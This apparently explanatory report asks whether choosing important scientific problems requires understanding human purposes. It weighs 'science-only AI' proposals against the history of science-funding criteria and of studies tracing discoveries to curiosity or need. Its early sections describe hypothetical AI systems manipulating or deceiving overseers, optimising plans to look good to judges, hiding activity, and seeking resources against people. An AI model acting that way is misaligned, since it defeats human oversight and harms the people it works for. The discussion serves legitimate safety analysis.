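# Does choosing important scientific problems require understanding human purposes?

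## What is being asked, and why does it matter for AI built without models of people?

Scientific research involves both solving problems and deciding which ones deserve the effort. Individual scientists, heads of laboratories and funding bodies all make this decision, known as problem choice. It draws on what people need and value, and on what a field is ready to tackle. Scientists and philosophers disagree about what makes a problem important, but someone can be brilliant at solving problems and still spend a career on questions that nobody is glad to have answered.

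The division between choosing problems and solving them matters more as machines get better at solving, because someone or something still has to pick the problems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI researchers, helped by AI agents, were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that "People still set our research priorities". Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, similarly argues that mathematics is more than proving theorems and that its creative core is conceptual discovery.

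Most AI systems could conceivably take over choosing problems as well, once they had learned enough about what people care about. But some AI safety researchers want to build advanced systems that know a great deal about science and engineering and as little as possible about people. This report uses "science-only AI" for a system that works only on science and engineering and is designed to avoid models of people. If choosing important problems requires understanding human purposes, a science-only AI cannot do the choosing. It would have to work on posed problems, which are problems that people have stated along with a way to recognise a solution.

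### Human models, explicit and implicit

A human model is a representation of human preferences, thinking or behaviour that a system learns or is given and can use to predict people. The term comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, who argued for doing without such models in a 2019 post, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment. Their plainest example is a machine-learning model that predicts with high accuracy whether people would approve of a described outcome. Much safety research deliberately builds models of this kind. Nobody can write down in full what people want, so designers let the machine learn it from choices, ratings and stated wishes.

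A system can also acquire a human model without anyone intending it. Even if a developer trains it only on abstract puzzles, those puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them, and more if the designers tuned them to stand in for problems that matter to people. An implicit human model is information about people that enters a system through its tasks, data or rewards.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding either is that people can check an AI's work more reliably when the AI knows little about them. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its designers test it on made-up cities, and the plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the AI knows only about transport, a plan that looks good to the judges is decent evidence of a good plan. If it also has a model of what the judges approve of, it may have put some effort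 into making the plan look good, and the judges cannot tell how much, because their own judgement is the test. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers, and whose marks become a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

The post also warns about bugs. A programming error could leave a system pursuing its objective without limit, or pursuing the opposite. That would be bad if the objective is puzzle solving, and plausibly much worse if it refers directly to human preferences. Manipulation is a related danger, since a good psychological model of people makes it far easier to hide activity from them or talk them round. A system that models people accurately would also need only a small design change to use that model against them. The post raises two more speculative concerns, about simulated people who might themselves matter morally and about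 agent-like subsystems, though it suggests the second effect is small.

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes a closely related idea. The AI it describes understands material objects and technology extremely well, but may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. According to the entry, this restriction is very severe, but the AI could still achieve some things large enough to change the world's situation.

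### What the restriction costs

Kumar and Garrabrant concede four difficulties, and the first, usefulness, matters most here. Human preferences are a source of information about which behaviour would be useful, and a system without human models lacks that source. They write that even if we had solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it would still not be obvious how to get from there to a better future. Their position therefore needs some way to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that make no reference to people, and they allow this to be done either by humans alone or by systems that do not model humans. If humans do it, the science-only AI works only on problems people give it. If the machine does it, something other than knowledge of people must guide the choice, and they do not propose what.

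The second difficulty is that implicit models of people are hard to keep out. A transit system is for people to use, so stating the task gives the machine some information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant do not extend the point to posed problems, but it applies directly, because a long list of problems that people have chosen is a record of what they care about. A system that received ten thousand questions about tumours, crop yields and cheaper batteries could in principle work out that the people who wrote them get ill, need food and pay for electricity. Leaving the choice of problems to people therefore does not keep the machine wholly ignorant of them. How much a determined reasoner could infer is an open question, but it would be far less than a system learns from reading novels.

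The third difficulty is specification. Explicit objectives are fragile because people usually leave out things they care about. Someone who asks for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme may forget to add that it must not be toxic to the patient. One remedy is to state the objective more loosely and let the machine infer what the person meant, but nobody currently knows how to automate that inference without modelling the person. A science-only AI therefore leaves more of the specification to whoever states the problem.

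The last consideration is competitiveness. Modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, for reasons unrelated to understanding the request. Developers may also want to copy certain aspects of human thinking, and those aspects may carry information about human preferences that is hard to remove. A commenter under the Arbital entry says it would be "shocking" if people accepted so large a loss of efficacy for the sake of safety. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their arguments are decisive. They conclude that designers should model humans very well or not at all, and should decide which early on.

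### The STEM AI proposal

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) contains the best-known concrete version of a science-only AI. Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The proposal is to train a model purely on abstract problems from those subjects and use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes internally, to check that it is not modeling anything outside its sandbox.

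Hubinger rates every proposal on four criteria. Two concern safety, namely whether the training objective is one we would want a model to pursue and whether training produces a model that pursues it. He is pessimistic about the objective because he thinks that, in the limit, the models that perform best on such problems would probably have instrumental goals that set them against people. The hope is to stop that kind of optimisation from arising in practice, which may be easier when the model has no humans to think about. Even then, a model that considers only science could build another model that considers other things. To deal with this, he suggests that developers could either try to prevent the model from running any internal optimisation or make sure that any optimisation it runs is short-sighted, judging each output by a fixed standard and ignoring its later consequences.

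The other two counts are ease of training and usefulness. Hubinger leaves open how hard training on scientific problems would be compared with training on language. A system confined to science would have far fewer uses than a general one, but he thinks solving purely scientific problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses. His most serious objection is that STEM AI cannot work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because its own safety depends on not modelling people. It might produce powerful technology that makes other advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be safe. Steering it towards something like whole-brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain in a computer, might help, though he is doubtful.

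Hubinger does not mention that people chose the problems in those examples. Biologists wanted to know how proteins fold long before any machine could tell them, and physicians decided which illnesses count as major. The estimate of huge gains assumes a supply of well-chosen problems, and the proposal does not cover who would choose more once the obvious ones were gone.

### Garrabrant and Shah

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, has been the sharpest critic of the approach. In comments on the 2019 post, he put the usefulness objection in terms of information. Picking the behaviour we want from N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits, since each bit halves the remaining possibilities. A general rule such as "prefer actions with little impact" supplies only a few bits. He argued that the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what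 humans want. Such systems would understand humans well, which is what the approach tries to avoid. By the same reasoning, someone who poses a problem is supplying some of those bits themselves.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a debate the two held in February 2021. Garrabrant's reasons had shifted by then, and he now cared most about whether an overseer could tell good behaviour from bad by looking inside the system. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he had no hope that they could distinguish a model that thinks about people legitimately from one that is trying to manipulate them. If the system is kept from thinking about people at all, the overseer needs to make only the first distinction.

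Shah replied that systems can model humans to different degrees, and that the task mostly determines the degree. A system that does physics needs to know little about people, however its developers train it, while one that does marketing needs to know a lot. Garrabrant objected that some training methods give a system information about people regardless of its task. One example is iterated distillation and amplification, in which AI systems learn from human experts who themselves have AI helpers. The humans also oversee how the system reaches its answers, and their oversight conveys much of what it is to be human. Shah agreed that feedback on a system's process depends on people more than feedback on its results, which can be fairly independent of them. For a physics system, he said, process feedback might multiply the human information tenfold (a number he said he had made up), whereas for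 a marketing system it would add about one per cent.

Avoiding human models makes AI harder to oversee. If nobody tells the system how to reason, it has to discover reasoning through something like an evolutionary search, and the result may be alien and hard to inspect. The two men agreed that this risk is hard to compare with the risk of manipulation because the two differ in kind. Shah thought the science-only route was less dangerous for systems somewhat smarter than humans, but much more frightening beyond that. He reasoned that a vastly capable system with any goals at all would have reason to seek resources, would study the people who hold them, and would learn fast.

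Shah and Garrabrant were both guarded about usefulness. Shah thought a machine without human models could almost certainly do superhuman scientific work in some cases, and he cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he would bet against training good scientific reasoning in general that way, because learning it from humans looks so much easier. Garrabrant imagined a system that becomes very good at tasks that brute force could solve in principle, such as Go, where the rules define exactly what counts as winning. People would then translate scientific aims into tasks of that form. He admitted he did not know how to get from there to, say, reliable brain scanning. When Steven Byrnes, in the audience, asked for another plausible path, Garrabrant could not offer one in terms of physics as it exists today.

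Shah ended the conversation slightly more interested in the idea but still unwilling to put resources into it. By his account, both of them thought it was unlikely to work, but they disagreed about whether the alternatives were any better. Garrabrant was not satisfied with any of the alternatives and wanted several approaches tried. Shah noted in his summary that they mostly did not discuss usefulness.

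### The two questions that remain

They left aside two questions. The first is whether a science-only AI must be given its problems, or could choose them well by a standard that makes no reference to people, such as novelty or how much a result simplifies what is already known. The second is how much it could still discover if it must be given them. The first question also bears on safety, because a system that picks its own problems and pursues them over years begins to resemble an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a related system, the "Scientist AI", that is designed to be non-agentic.

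We cannot settle either question by looking at today's language models, because none of them is a science-only AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes developers making them by scraping the internet and digitising the world's books. People wrote nearly all of that text. When a model suggests a research question that scientists find worthwhile, it may be drawing on a vast number of passages in which scientists explained what they found worthwhile.

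Filtering knowledge of people out of training text would be a much larger job than any filtering developers have tried. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to remove one narrow topic, knowledge useful for biological weapons, from a model's training data. A check for telltale terms let 91.58 per cent of the documents through without further review, and a classifier examined some of the rest. Knowledge of people has no comparable set of terms. It appears in the choice of examples in a physics textbook and in the opening paragraph of almost every scientific paper, which explains why the work matters. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested starting instead with systems that learn in virtual environments generated by a program. The systems built along these lines so far, most notably Go players, are narrow, and people chose the game they would learn.

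## What makes a scientific problem important?

A machine could choose important problems without considering people only if some standard of importance doesn't refer to people. Scientists and philosophers have proposed several standards, which require different amounts of knowledge about people.

Philosophers of science divide research into three activities: generating ideas, deciding which to work on, and accepting some as established knowledge. Problem choice belongs to the second, which they call pursuit. Evidence can in principle settle whether to accept a claim, but not whether to pursue it. A chemist may reasonably spend a year on a hypothesis she thinks is probably false if the test is cheap and a positive result would matter enough. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) lists the questions researchers ask at this stage: whether an idea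 is minimally plausible, whether it is interesting, whether it fits the evidence, and whether it would unify or explain anything. Researchers often apply these criteria without writing them down.

Ting and his co-authors also borrow a distinction from Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems. A well-structured problem has a clear goal and an unambiguous test of success, while an ill-structured one must be formulated before anyone can attempt it. A posed problem, in this report's sense, is close to Simon's well-structured problem. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi makes a parallel distinction between execution-level and agenda-setting uses of machine learning. He classes AlphaFold as execution because people had already decided what the question was and why answering it would matter.

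### Three kinds of knowledge about people

The phrase "understanding human purposes" covers three kinds of knowledge that a machine could have separately.

A machine could know facts about people's needs, such as that a disease kills 400,000 people a year. Using such facts takes no insight into human minds. The machine could also have weights on those needs, meaning how much one fewer death counts compared with cheaper electricity or an explanation of why galaxies spin as they do. Counting deaths or measuring galaxies will not reveal these weights, so people have to supply them or the machine has to infer them from what people do and say. Finally, it could have a psychological model, which predicts what people will think, want or do in situations that nobody has described to it in advance.

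Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about manipulation and misleading evidence apply mainly to the psychological model. A table of death rates hardly helps a machine manipulate its overseers. Weights are an intermediate case, because a list of them represents human preferences and allows some crude predictions about people. It is therefore strictly a human model, though a very limited one. If choosing problems well requires only facts and weights, people might give the machine both as a fixed list and keep it ignorant of nearly everything else about them. But a science-only AI cannot choose problems well if doing so requires a psychological model.

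### Readiness

Some of what makes a problem worth choosing has little to do with people. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems, even though solving them would bring fame and money. His reason was that nobody had an attack on them, meaning a reasonable way to begin. Whether an attack exists depends on the state of theory and instruments, and a machine that knew enough science could judge this without knowing anything about the people who would benefit.

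Having a reasonable way to attack a problem isn't enough to make it important, though, since anyone can think of a reasonable way to count the bricks in a city. Hamming knew this, and much of his talk is about doing significant work. But he didn't define "significant", telling his audience "you know what I mean". They probably did, because they were scientists with the same training and many of the same ambitions. A science-only AI would not have that background, so it could use Hamming's account to rule out problems that can't yet be attacked, but would get much less help choosing among the rest.

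Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had made readiness one of his tests two decades earlier, in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). He asked how a government should divide money between large fields of science, and distinguished internal criteria from external ones. Internal criteria come from within the field and concern how well its scientists do the work. The two he named were whether the field is ripe for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. Weinberg thought that behavioural scientists were good and that their subject bore on every part of human life, but he doubted that they could see how to attack their important problems. He therefore concluded that their tiny budget was about right.

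Judging competence involves people, since a panel has to know who the good researchers are. When a machine chooses its own problems, the equivalent question is what the machine can do. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave a rule for individuals that applies easily to machines too. He said scientists should choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for them, since an easy problem leaves some of their ability idle and an impossible one wastes all of it.

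The resources needed to study a problem also matter. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, whom Ting and colleagues quote, thought that hypotheses were so numerous, and testing them took so many resources, that economy would override every other consideration. Ting and colleagues also warn that as AI makes some kinds of work much easier, researchers may drift towards that work, and will find the drift hard to notice if they have never said what they thought was important.

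### Why a field cannot vouch for itself

Weinberg gave more weight to his three external criteria, technological merit, scientific merit and social merit, which concern why anyone should pursue a field at all. He thought experts could answer "how" from inside a field, but not "why". He had watched expert panels advise the government, and panels of oceanographers invariably recommended more money for oceanography. He wrote that judge, jury, plaintiff and defendant were usually the same people on such panels. Scientific journals had a milder form of the same weakness, because referees check whether a paper follows the field's rules but seldom ask whether the rules are any good.

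Weinberg thought that, other things being equal, the field with the most scientific merit is the one that contributes most to the disciplines around it, so he wanted people from neighbouring fields on every panel. In support, he cited the mathematician John von Neumann's warning that a branch of mathematics far from its empirical sources is liable to split into many insignificant branches. Von Neumann thought that neighbouring subjects with closer ties to experience, or the influence of people with exceptionally good taste, could protect against this.

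Scientific merit in this sense is one of Weinberg's three criteria external to a field, but it need not refer to human welfare. A science-only AI that knew how fields depend on one another could look for gaps in one field that hold up progress in several others, and could judge those gaps important without consulting anybody. It could therefore apply this criterion, at least in part.

How large a part is less clear, because two eminent physicists accepted this criterion and reached opposite conclusions. Weinberg had given high-energy physics low grades. He thought it had the best people and endless interesting work, but he saw few discoveries there that bore strongly on the rest of science, and he believed it had essentially no direct value to technology or welfare. It also required a great deal of money and, above all, many talented people. He and Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, the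 European particle physics laboratory, argued the point in *Two Open Letters* (1964). Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria and even the sharper definition of scientific merit, but he could not see how the structure of the proton and neutron, which make up all ordinary matter, could be remote from the rest of science.

Weinberg and Weisskopf disagreed partly about a forecast, and a machine might eventually forecast better than either man. They also disagreed about what it means for one field to illuminate a neighbouring one. Weisskopf's example was the discovery that certain nuclear processes differ from their mirror images. He thought it qualified because it changed how physicists thought about symmetry in nature, even though it made little practical difference to other disciplines. Weinberg asked which fields were being held up. His comparison was with 1926, when all of physical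 science was held up for lack of quantum mechanics, especially the parts that deal with the solids and chemicals people can touch. A machine could measure such delays fairly directly, but it would also need Weinberg's preference for the tangible world to apply his criterion in full, and some measure of depth to apply Weisskopf's.

Weinberg also conceded that the uses of a discovery can be hard to predict. When physicists first discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structures of molecules. He answered that hard choices arise only in "Big Science", where projects make serious demands on society. He strongly favoured supporting work that scored zero on every external criterion, provided it was ripe, competent and cheap. On that argument, a science-only AI whose research used little more than computing time might be free to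 follow internal criteria alone. It would lose that freedom when it asked for a new accelerator, or when the computing became expensive.

### What scientists find interesting

Polanyi thought scientists collectively should judge which problems are important, and he opposed steering research by its usefulness. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, which Polanyi took to be such a use. He argued that if two well-informed people could not foresee this application in 1945, Einstein could not have chosen the problem with it in mind some fifty years earlier. Polanyi concluded that society can stop science or damage it but cannot shape it. Weinberg thought such surprises were the exception, and that most basic research done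 for a practical programme could be connected at least crudely to the programme's technological goal.

Even Polanyi's purely scientific standards of plausibility, scientific value and originality depend on people, though to different degrees. Plausibility depends on current theory. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published experiments suggesting that hydrogen atoms could transfer surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the work, but none of them believed it or tried to repeat it, and they seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it. A machine could also reject the result because it was implausible under the theory of the time.

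Scientific value has three components: accuracy, systematic importance (the breadth of theory that a result supports), and the intrinsic interest of the subject. In Polanyi's comparison, physics scores higher than biology on the first two, but biology makes up for this because living things are much more interesting than inanimate ones. Presumably they are more interesting to people, who are alive themselves. A chooser of problems that gave no extra credit for life would move effort from biology to physics without making any error in either subject.

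Polanyi judged originality by the test patent offices use, which is how surprised people familiar with the subject ought to be. If this means how surprised actual scientists would be, a machine would need a psychological model of scientists to predict it. If it means how improbable a result is given everything already established, knowledge of the science is enough. The word "ought" allows the second reading, and an AI that knew only science would have to rely on that reading.

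Polanyi's most serious challenge to any list of criteria is his claim that nobody can formulate the methods of science explicitly, and that its standards of merit pass from master to apprentice, as they do in the arts. If he was right, people could not write out their standards for a machine. It would have to learn them from examples of what scientists have admired, and would thereby acquire an implicit human model. Polanyi asserted this more than he demonstrated it, and government advisers have since written down criteria that they found useful. But assigning a score for "fundamental new understanding" still takes somebody with the training he described.

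The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the importance of a scientific problem depends on people. His 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* compares scientific theories to maps. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, but no map shows everything, and what it includes reflects what its users care about. Scientists likewise have potentially infinitely many things to study and take up those that are, as Kitcher puts it in a passage quoted in the Carnegie Council's review of the book, "significant for people at a particular stage in the evolution of human culture". According to another review, *Science and the Common Good* (2002), the main change from Kitcher's earlier views is that he gives up the idea of a single standard of scientific significance. He instead holds that significance depends on context, which leads him to an ideal of democratic deliberation about research that he calls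 well-ordered science.

Kitcher's account includes fields with few practical uses, such as cosmology and palaeontology, because he counts natural curiosity as a source of importance. Some questions matter because people want to know the answers. Others matter because they bear on further questions, and Kitcher maps these connections in significance graphs. Someone may care how a particular enzyme folds only because the answer bears on how cells divide, and care about cell division because of cancer or plain curiosity about growth.

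A science-only AI could do much of the work on such a graph. The links between questions are mostly technical, and a machine that knew biology well might find some that people had missed. But it could not supply the final questions, which are important because people want the answers for their own sake or for their use. People would have to give the machine a list of these questions rather than a rule for producing them, because Kitcher leaves natural curiosity largely unanalysed.

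### Could people hand over a fixed list?

Facts and weights matter most for social merit, which Weinberg called his most controversial criterion. He pointed out that someone has to define a society's values, and that even then it may be hard to tell whether a project advances them. He thought hardly anyone disputes that more food and less sickness are good, and that it is often possible to guess whether a piece of research will help. He found national prestige much harder to judge, and wondered how anyone would decide whether a man on the moon brings more of it than a polio vaccine. In his 1964 sequel he assumed that society had already settled its goals and asked only what followed for the science budget.

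That assumption describes the fixed list fairly exactly. People state the goals and how much each counts, and the machine works out which research serves them. The nuclear physicist D. Allan Bromley, who was science adviser to President George H. W. Bush, proposed something close to it for human committees. Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, suggested scoring research from 1 to 10 on each of six questions and adding up the scores. The questions ask how far the work could

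- provide fundamental new understanding of the universe,
- affect other areas of research,
- lead to new generic technologies,
- contribute to national security, economic competitiveness or quality of life,
- earn a return on facilities already built, and
- put the country at or near the international frontier.

Only the fourth question is clearly about human needs, although the last also reflects the interests of a particular nation. Bromley treated the plain sum as a first approximation and suggested that a committee could refine it by agreeing on different weights beforehand. But the plain sum already weights the questions equally, so quality of life, security and competitiveness together count for as much as the return on an old telescope.

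Bromley's experience gives some support to the idea of a list, though a list of problems goes out of date much faster than a list of criteria for choosing them. He noted that priorities changed almost overnight on 11 September 2001, while the criteria behind them remained largely valid. A list of criteria and weights might therefore last for years, provided that somebody kept the facts about needs up to date. By Bromley's account, the US government funded astronomy projects for about forty years roughly in the order that astronomy committees recommended, and astronomers became reluctant to change items partway down the queue. That left little room for surprises such as the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

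Reasons can also go out of date, because discoveries produce outcomes that nobody thought to weigh. A list drawn up in 1900 might well have included cheaper energy, which would have favoured research leading to nuclear reactors, but it would not have covered how to weigh reactors against weapons that could destroy a city. A machine that met such a case could stop and ask, in which case people would have to keep adding to the list, or it could extrapolate from the weights it had. Extrapolating means guessing what people would want, and guessing better requires a better model of people.

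Some choices also depend on how people will behave. Weinberg's sequel considers a government with $200 million a year to spend on slowing population growth in India. It could fund research into fertility and better contraceptives, or it could distribute existing devices and pay women to accept them. He called this choice a matter of tactics, but the value of the research depends on whether people would use what already exists. Past surveys might show this, but someone has to predict whether people would use a product that nobody has seen yet.

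### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory can take on only one of three problems. The numbers are invented. Internal value is how far a solution would advance the problem's own field, and external value is how much it would improve human welfare. For brevity, external value here excludes benefits to neighbouring sciences.

| Problem | Chance of success | Internal value (0–10) | External value (0–10) | Cost |
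|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an odd magnetic state in a rare alloy | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Find a compound that kills a parasite infecting ten million people | 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Find a cheaper catalyst for making fertiliser | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |

A simple rule scores a problem by multiplying each of its two values by a weight, adding the results, multiplying the sum by the chance of success and dividing by the cost. With equal weights, the alloy scores 0.5 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 2 = 1.25. Each of three sets of weights gives a different problem the highest score.

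| Weight on internal / external value | Alloy | Parasite | Catalyst | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.85 | 0.72 | 1.25 | Alloy, catalyst, parasite |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.32 | Catalyst, alloy, parasite |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.68 | 1.39 | Parasite, catalyst, alloy |

The facts about the alloy, the parasite and the catalyst are the same in every row. The catalyst ranks first only when the weight on internal value is between about 0.41 and 0.53, so a modest disagreement about weights is enough to change the decision.

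The chance of success and the cost have little to do with people, and a science-only AI might estimate both better than the laboratory. Internal value is mostly a technical matter once someone has decided what counts as progress in the field, though Polanyi's intrinsic interest may still affect it. External value depends on facts about needs, such as the ten million infections and the price farmers pay for fertiliser. But scoring the parasite 10 and the fertiliser 6 for external value already weighs sickness against food, before anyone sets the weights in the second table, which come entirely from people.

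The parasite's score of 10 for external value also assumes that patients will take the drug. If it made them so ill that half stopped taking it, and external value fell to 5, the parasite problem would score 0.88 in the bottom row and the catalyst would win. If doctors already knew the dropout rate for similar drugs, they could give the machine that figure as one more fact. For an unfamiliar kind of treatment, either people would have to estimate the rate or the machine would need some model of how patients behave.

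## Have major discoveries come from curiosity or from need?

If useful discoveries came mostly from scientists who gave no thought to use, a science-only AI might not need to consider human needs. It could choose problems by each field's internal criteria, and people could search its results for useful ones. Defenders of basic research have long held that human science works roughly this way. Since the 1960s, several groups of researchers have tried to check this by tracing weapons, inventions and medical treatments back to the work behind them. Their answers differ widely.

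### The case for curiosity

The best-known case for curiosity is *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), an essay by Abraham Flexner, the American educator who was the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Flexner recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi's contribution to radio was practically negligible. He argued that James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887 and 1888, neither with any interest in uses, and that Marconi had only supplied the last technical detail.

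Flexner thought this was typical, and that most of the great discoveries that later benefited humanity came from curiosity alone. He cites Michael Faraday on electricity, and the mathematicians whose abstract group theory became the basis of the quantum theory of spectra. His most detailed case is Paul Ehrlich, who as a medical student at Strasbourg in the 1870s neglected his dissections to spend hours staining tissue with dyes. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things, and the professor let him carry on. A fellow student, Carl Weigert, then used Ehrlich's methods to tell bacteria apart, and Ehrlich developed the blood stains that became routine in hospitals.

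Flexner did not claim that all research would prove useful. He admitted that his policy would free some harmless cranks and waste some money. He would have defended free inquiry even if nothing useful came of it, as he defended music. He also said that the benefits of bacteriology far outweighed all the waste in developing it, but he gave no figures for either.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, turned the argument into policy. In *Science the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the President that basic research was "the pacemaker of technological progress", because new products, jobs and weapons all require new knowledge and only basic research can supply it. He credited the war's medical advances to findings that scientists had accumulated in peacetime. He also held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends. The political scientist Donald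 Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, observes that many people have wanted to treat this remark as a definition of basic research. Bush's own plans left more room for practical ends. A speaker in Issues in Science and Technology's *Creating a “High-Minded Enterprise”* notes that Bush's first design for a national research foundation gave military research equal emphasis, because he thought it drove the research community.

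### The case for need

People working on practical problems have also made fundamental discoveries. Sadi Carnot laid the groundwork for thermodynamics in 1824 while asking how much work a steam engine could do. Some of Flexner's own examples also began with practical problems. By his account, mathematicians invented probability theory to rationalise gambling and failed at that, but gave insurers and physicists an essential tool. Louis Pasteur studied beer brewing and diseased grapevines, and drew far-reaching theoretical conclusions from both. Ehrlich later found a drug against syphilis after searching for one for years.

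Flexner thought such cases arose because scientists had accumulated so much "useless" knowledge that the time was ripe to apply it to practical questions. That may be right, but it means that practical need determined the question and its timing. Even Maxwell was less detached from practical concerns than Flexner suggested. In the 1860s he worked on a British Association committee that set a standard unit of electrical resistance, which telegraph engineers badly wanted.

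The general argument for need is that a practical problem helps researchers choose among countless questions and puts them in touch with people who are waiting for the answer. Examples cannot settle how often need is a better guide than curiosity, because both sides can keep finding more of them.

### Two counts with opposite results

The US Department of Defense made the first large attempt at a count in the mid-1960s. It had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and officials and legislators wanted to know what the money had bought. The fullest account is *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of military and civilian specialists studied 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. They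 compared each with its predecessor, listed what was technically new, and used interviews to trace the new features back to the people responsible. They documented 710 "events", each a short period of work in which someone had a new idea and first showed that it was feasible.

The project distinguished two types of basic research by where the question comes from. Undirected research starts when a scientist observes something and ends with a report to other scientists. Directed research starts when someone states a problem and ends with a report to whoever stated it.

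*Project Hindsight* (1967), by the project's leaders, Sherwin and Isenson, found that the innovations behind new weapons came far more often from need than from curiosity. The project's teams classed about 91 per cent of the events they studied as technology and 9 per cent as science, and only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, as undirected science. About 61 per cent had a specific system requirement as their objective, and over 85 per cent of the technological events took place after a group working on the application had defined the problem. Sherwin and Isenson also reported that a new weapon outperformed its predecessor largely because many innovations worked together, and that only a tenth of those innovations had existed when engineers designed the older one.

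The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, sponsored its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can examine them). The researchers followed some lines of work back to the 1850s and sorted the key events into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70 per cent were nonmission research.

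### How far back to look

Much of the disagreement between TRACES and Hindsight comes from how far back they looked. TRACES found that nonmission research peaked between twenty and thirty years before the innovation it led to. Hindsight covered research only from 1945 onward, so its teams could look back just nine years from the start of the Bullpup missile's development in 1954 and eleven years from the Hound Dog's in 1956. They found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took twenty or more. Looking back nine to eleven years therefore catches a good deal of the directed research but misses most of the undirected research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded this, and said that nobody could validly draw conclusions from the project about the long-term value of undirected research.

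Looking further back introduces the opposite bias. Nobody could do mission-oriented research on video recorders in 1850, because nobody had thought of a video recorder. The further back a study traces an invention, the more of the research it finds must count as nonmission, whatever the researchers were trying to achieve. A physicist working on a problem in telegraphy in 1850 would count as doing nonmission research in a study of the video recorder. There is also no rule for where to stop, and an investigator could trace almost any machine back to Newton.

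The studies differed in other ways too. Because Hindsight's teams looked only for what a weapon had and its predecessor lacked, they left out any science that the older weapon already used. They also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better way of making a casing. According to the final report, it is doubtful that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor by looking for a smaller, tougher amplifier. The report also suggests that engineers get much of the benefit of undirected research through their education. About 92 per cent of the contributors whose backgrounds were known had degrees in science or engineering, and they relied on laws such as Newton's and Maxwell's, which no team would have recorded as recent events.

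Both sponsors had an interest in the answer. The Defense Department's research managers were defending a budget for research aimed at weapons, and the National Science Foundation was defending one for research with no particular aim. Hindsight tested whether its method depended on who applied it by having two teams study the same torpedo separately. One team examined almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 per cent of the other team's events. This agreement makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the results, but the teams could have shared a bias, since they used the same definitions and time window.

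### Heart and lung medicine

The medical scientists Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps tried to avoid hand-picking cases. In *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they asked physicians to vote for the most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous thirty years. They traced the top ten, which included open-heart surgery, back through the literature to 529 articles that they judged essential. Of these, 41 per cent reported work that had no connection, at the time, with the disease it later helped doctors treat.

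That figure is between those of the two earlier studies, and it supports the moderate view that undirected work matters a great deal but does not dominate. But it depends on someone deciding which articles were essential and what their writers intended. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason, in *Basic Research and Health* (2003), tried to repeat the exercise and concluded that the method was not reliable. When they used citation counts to study the research behind the care of newborn babies, they found that between 2 and 21 per cent of it was basic, depending on the definition. Because they studied a different field with a different method, their result does not refute the 41 per cent figure, but it makes it hard to treat that figure as a constant of medical research.

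### What a record of successes leaves out

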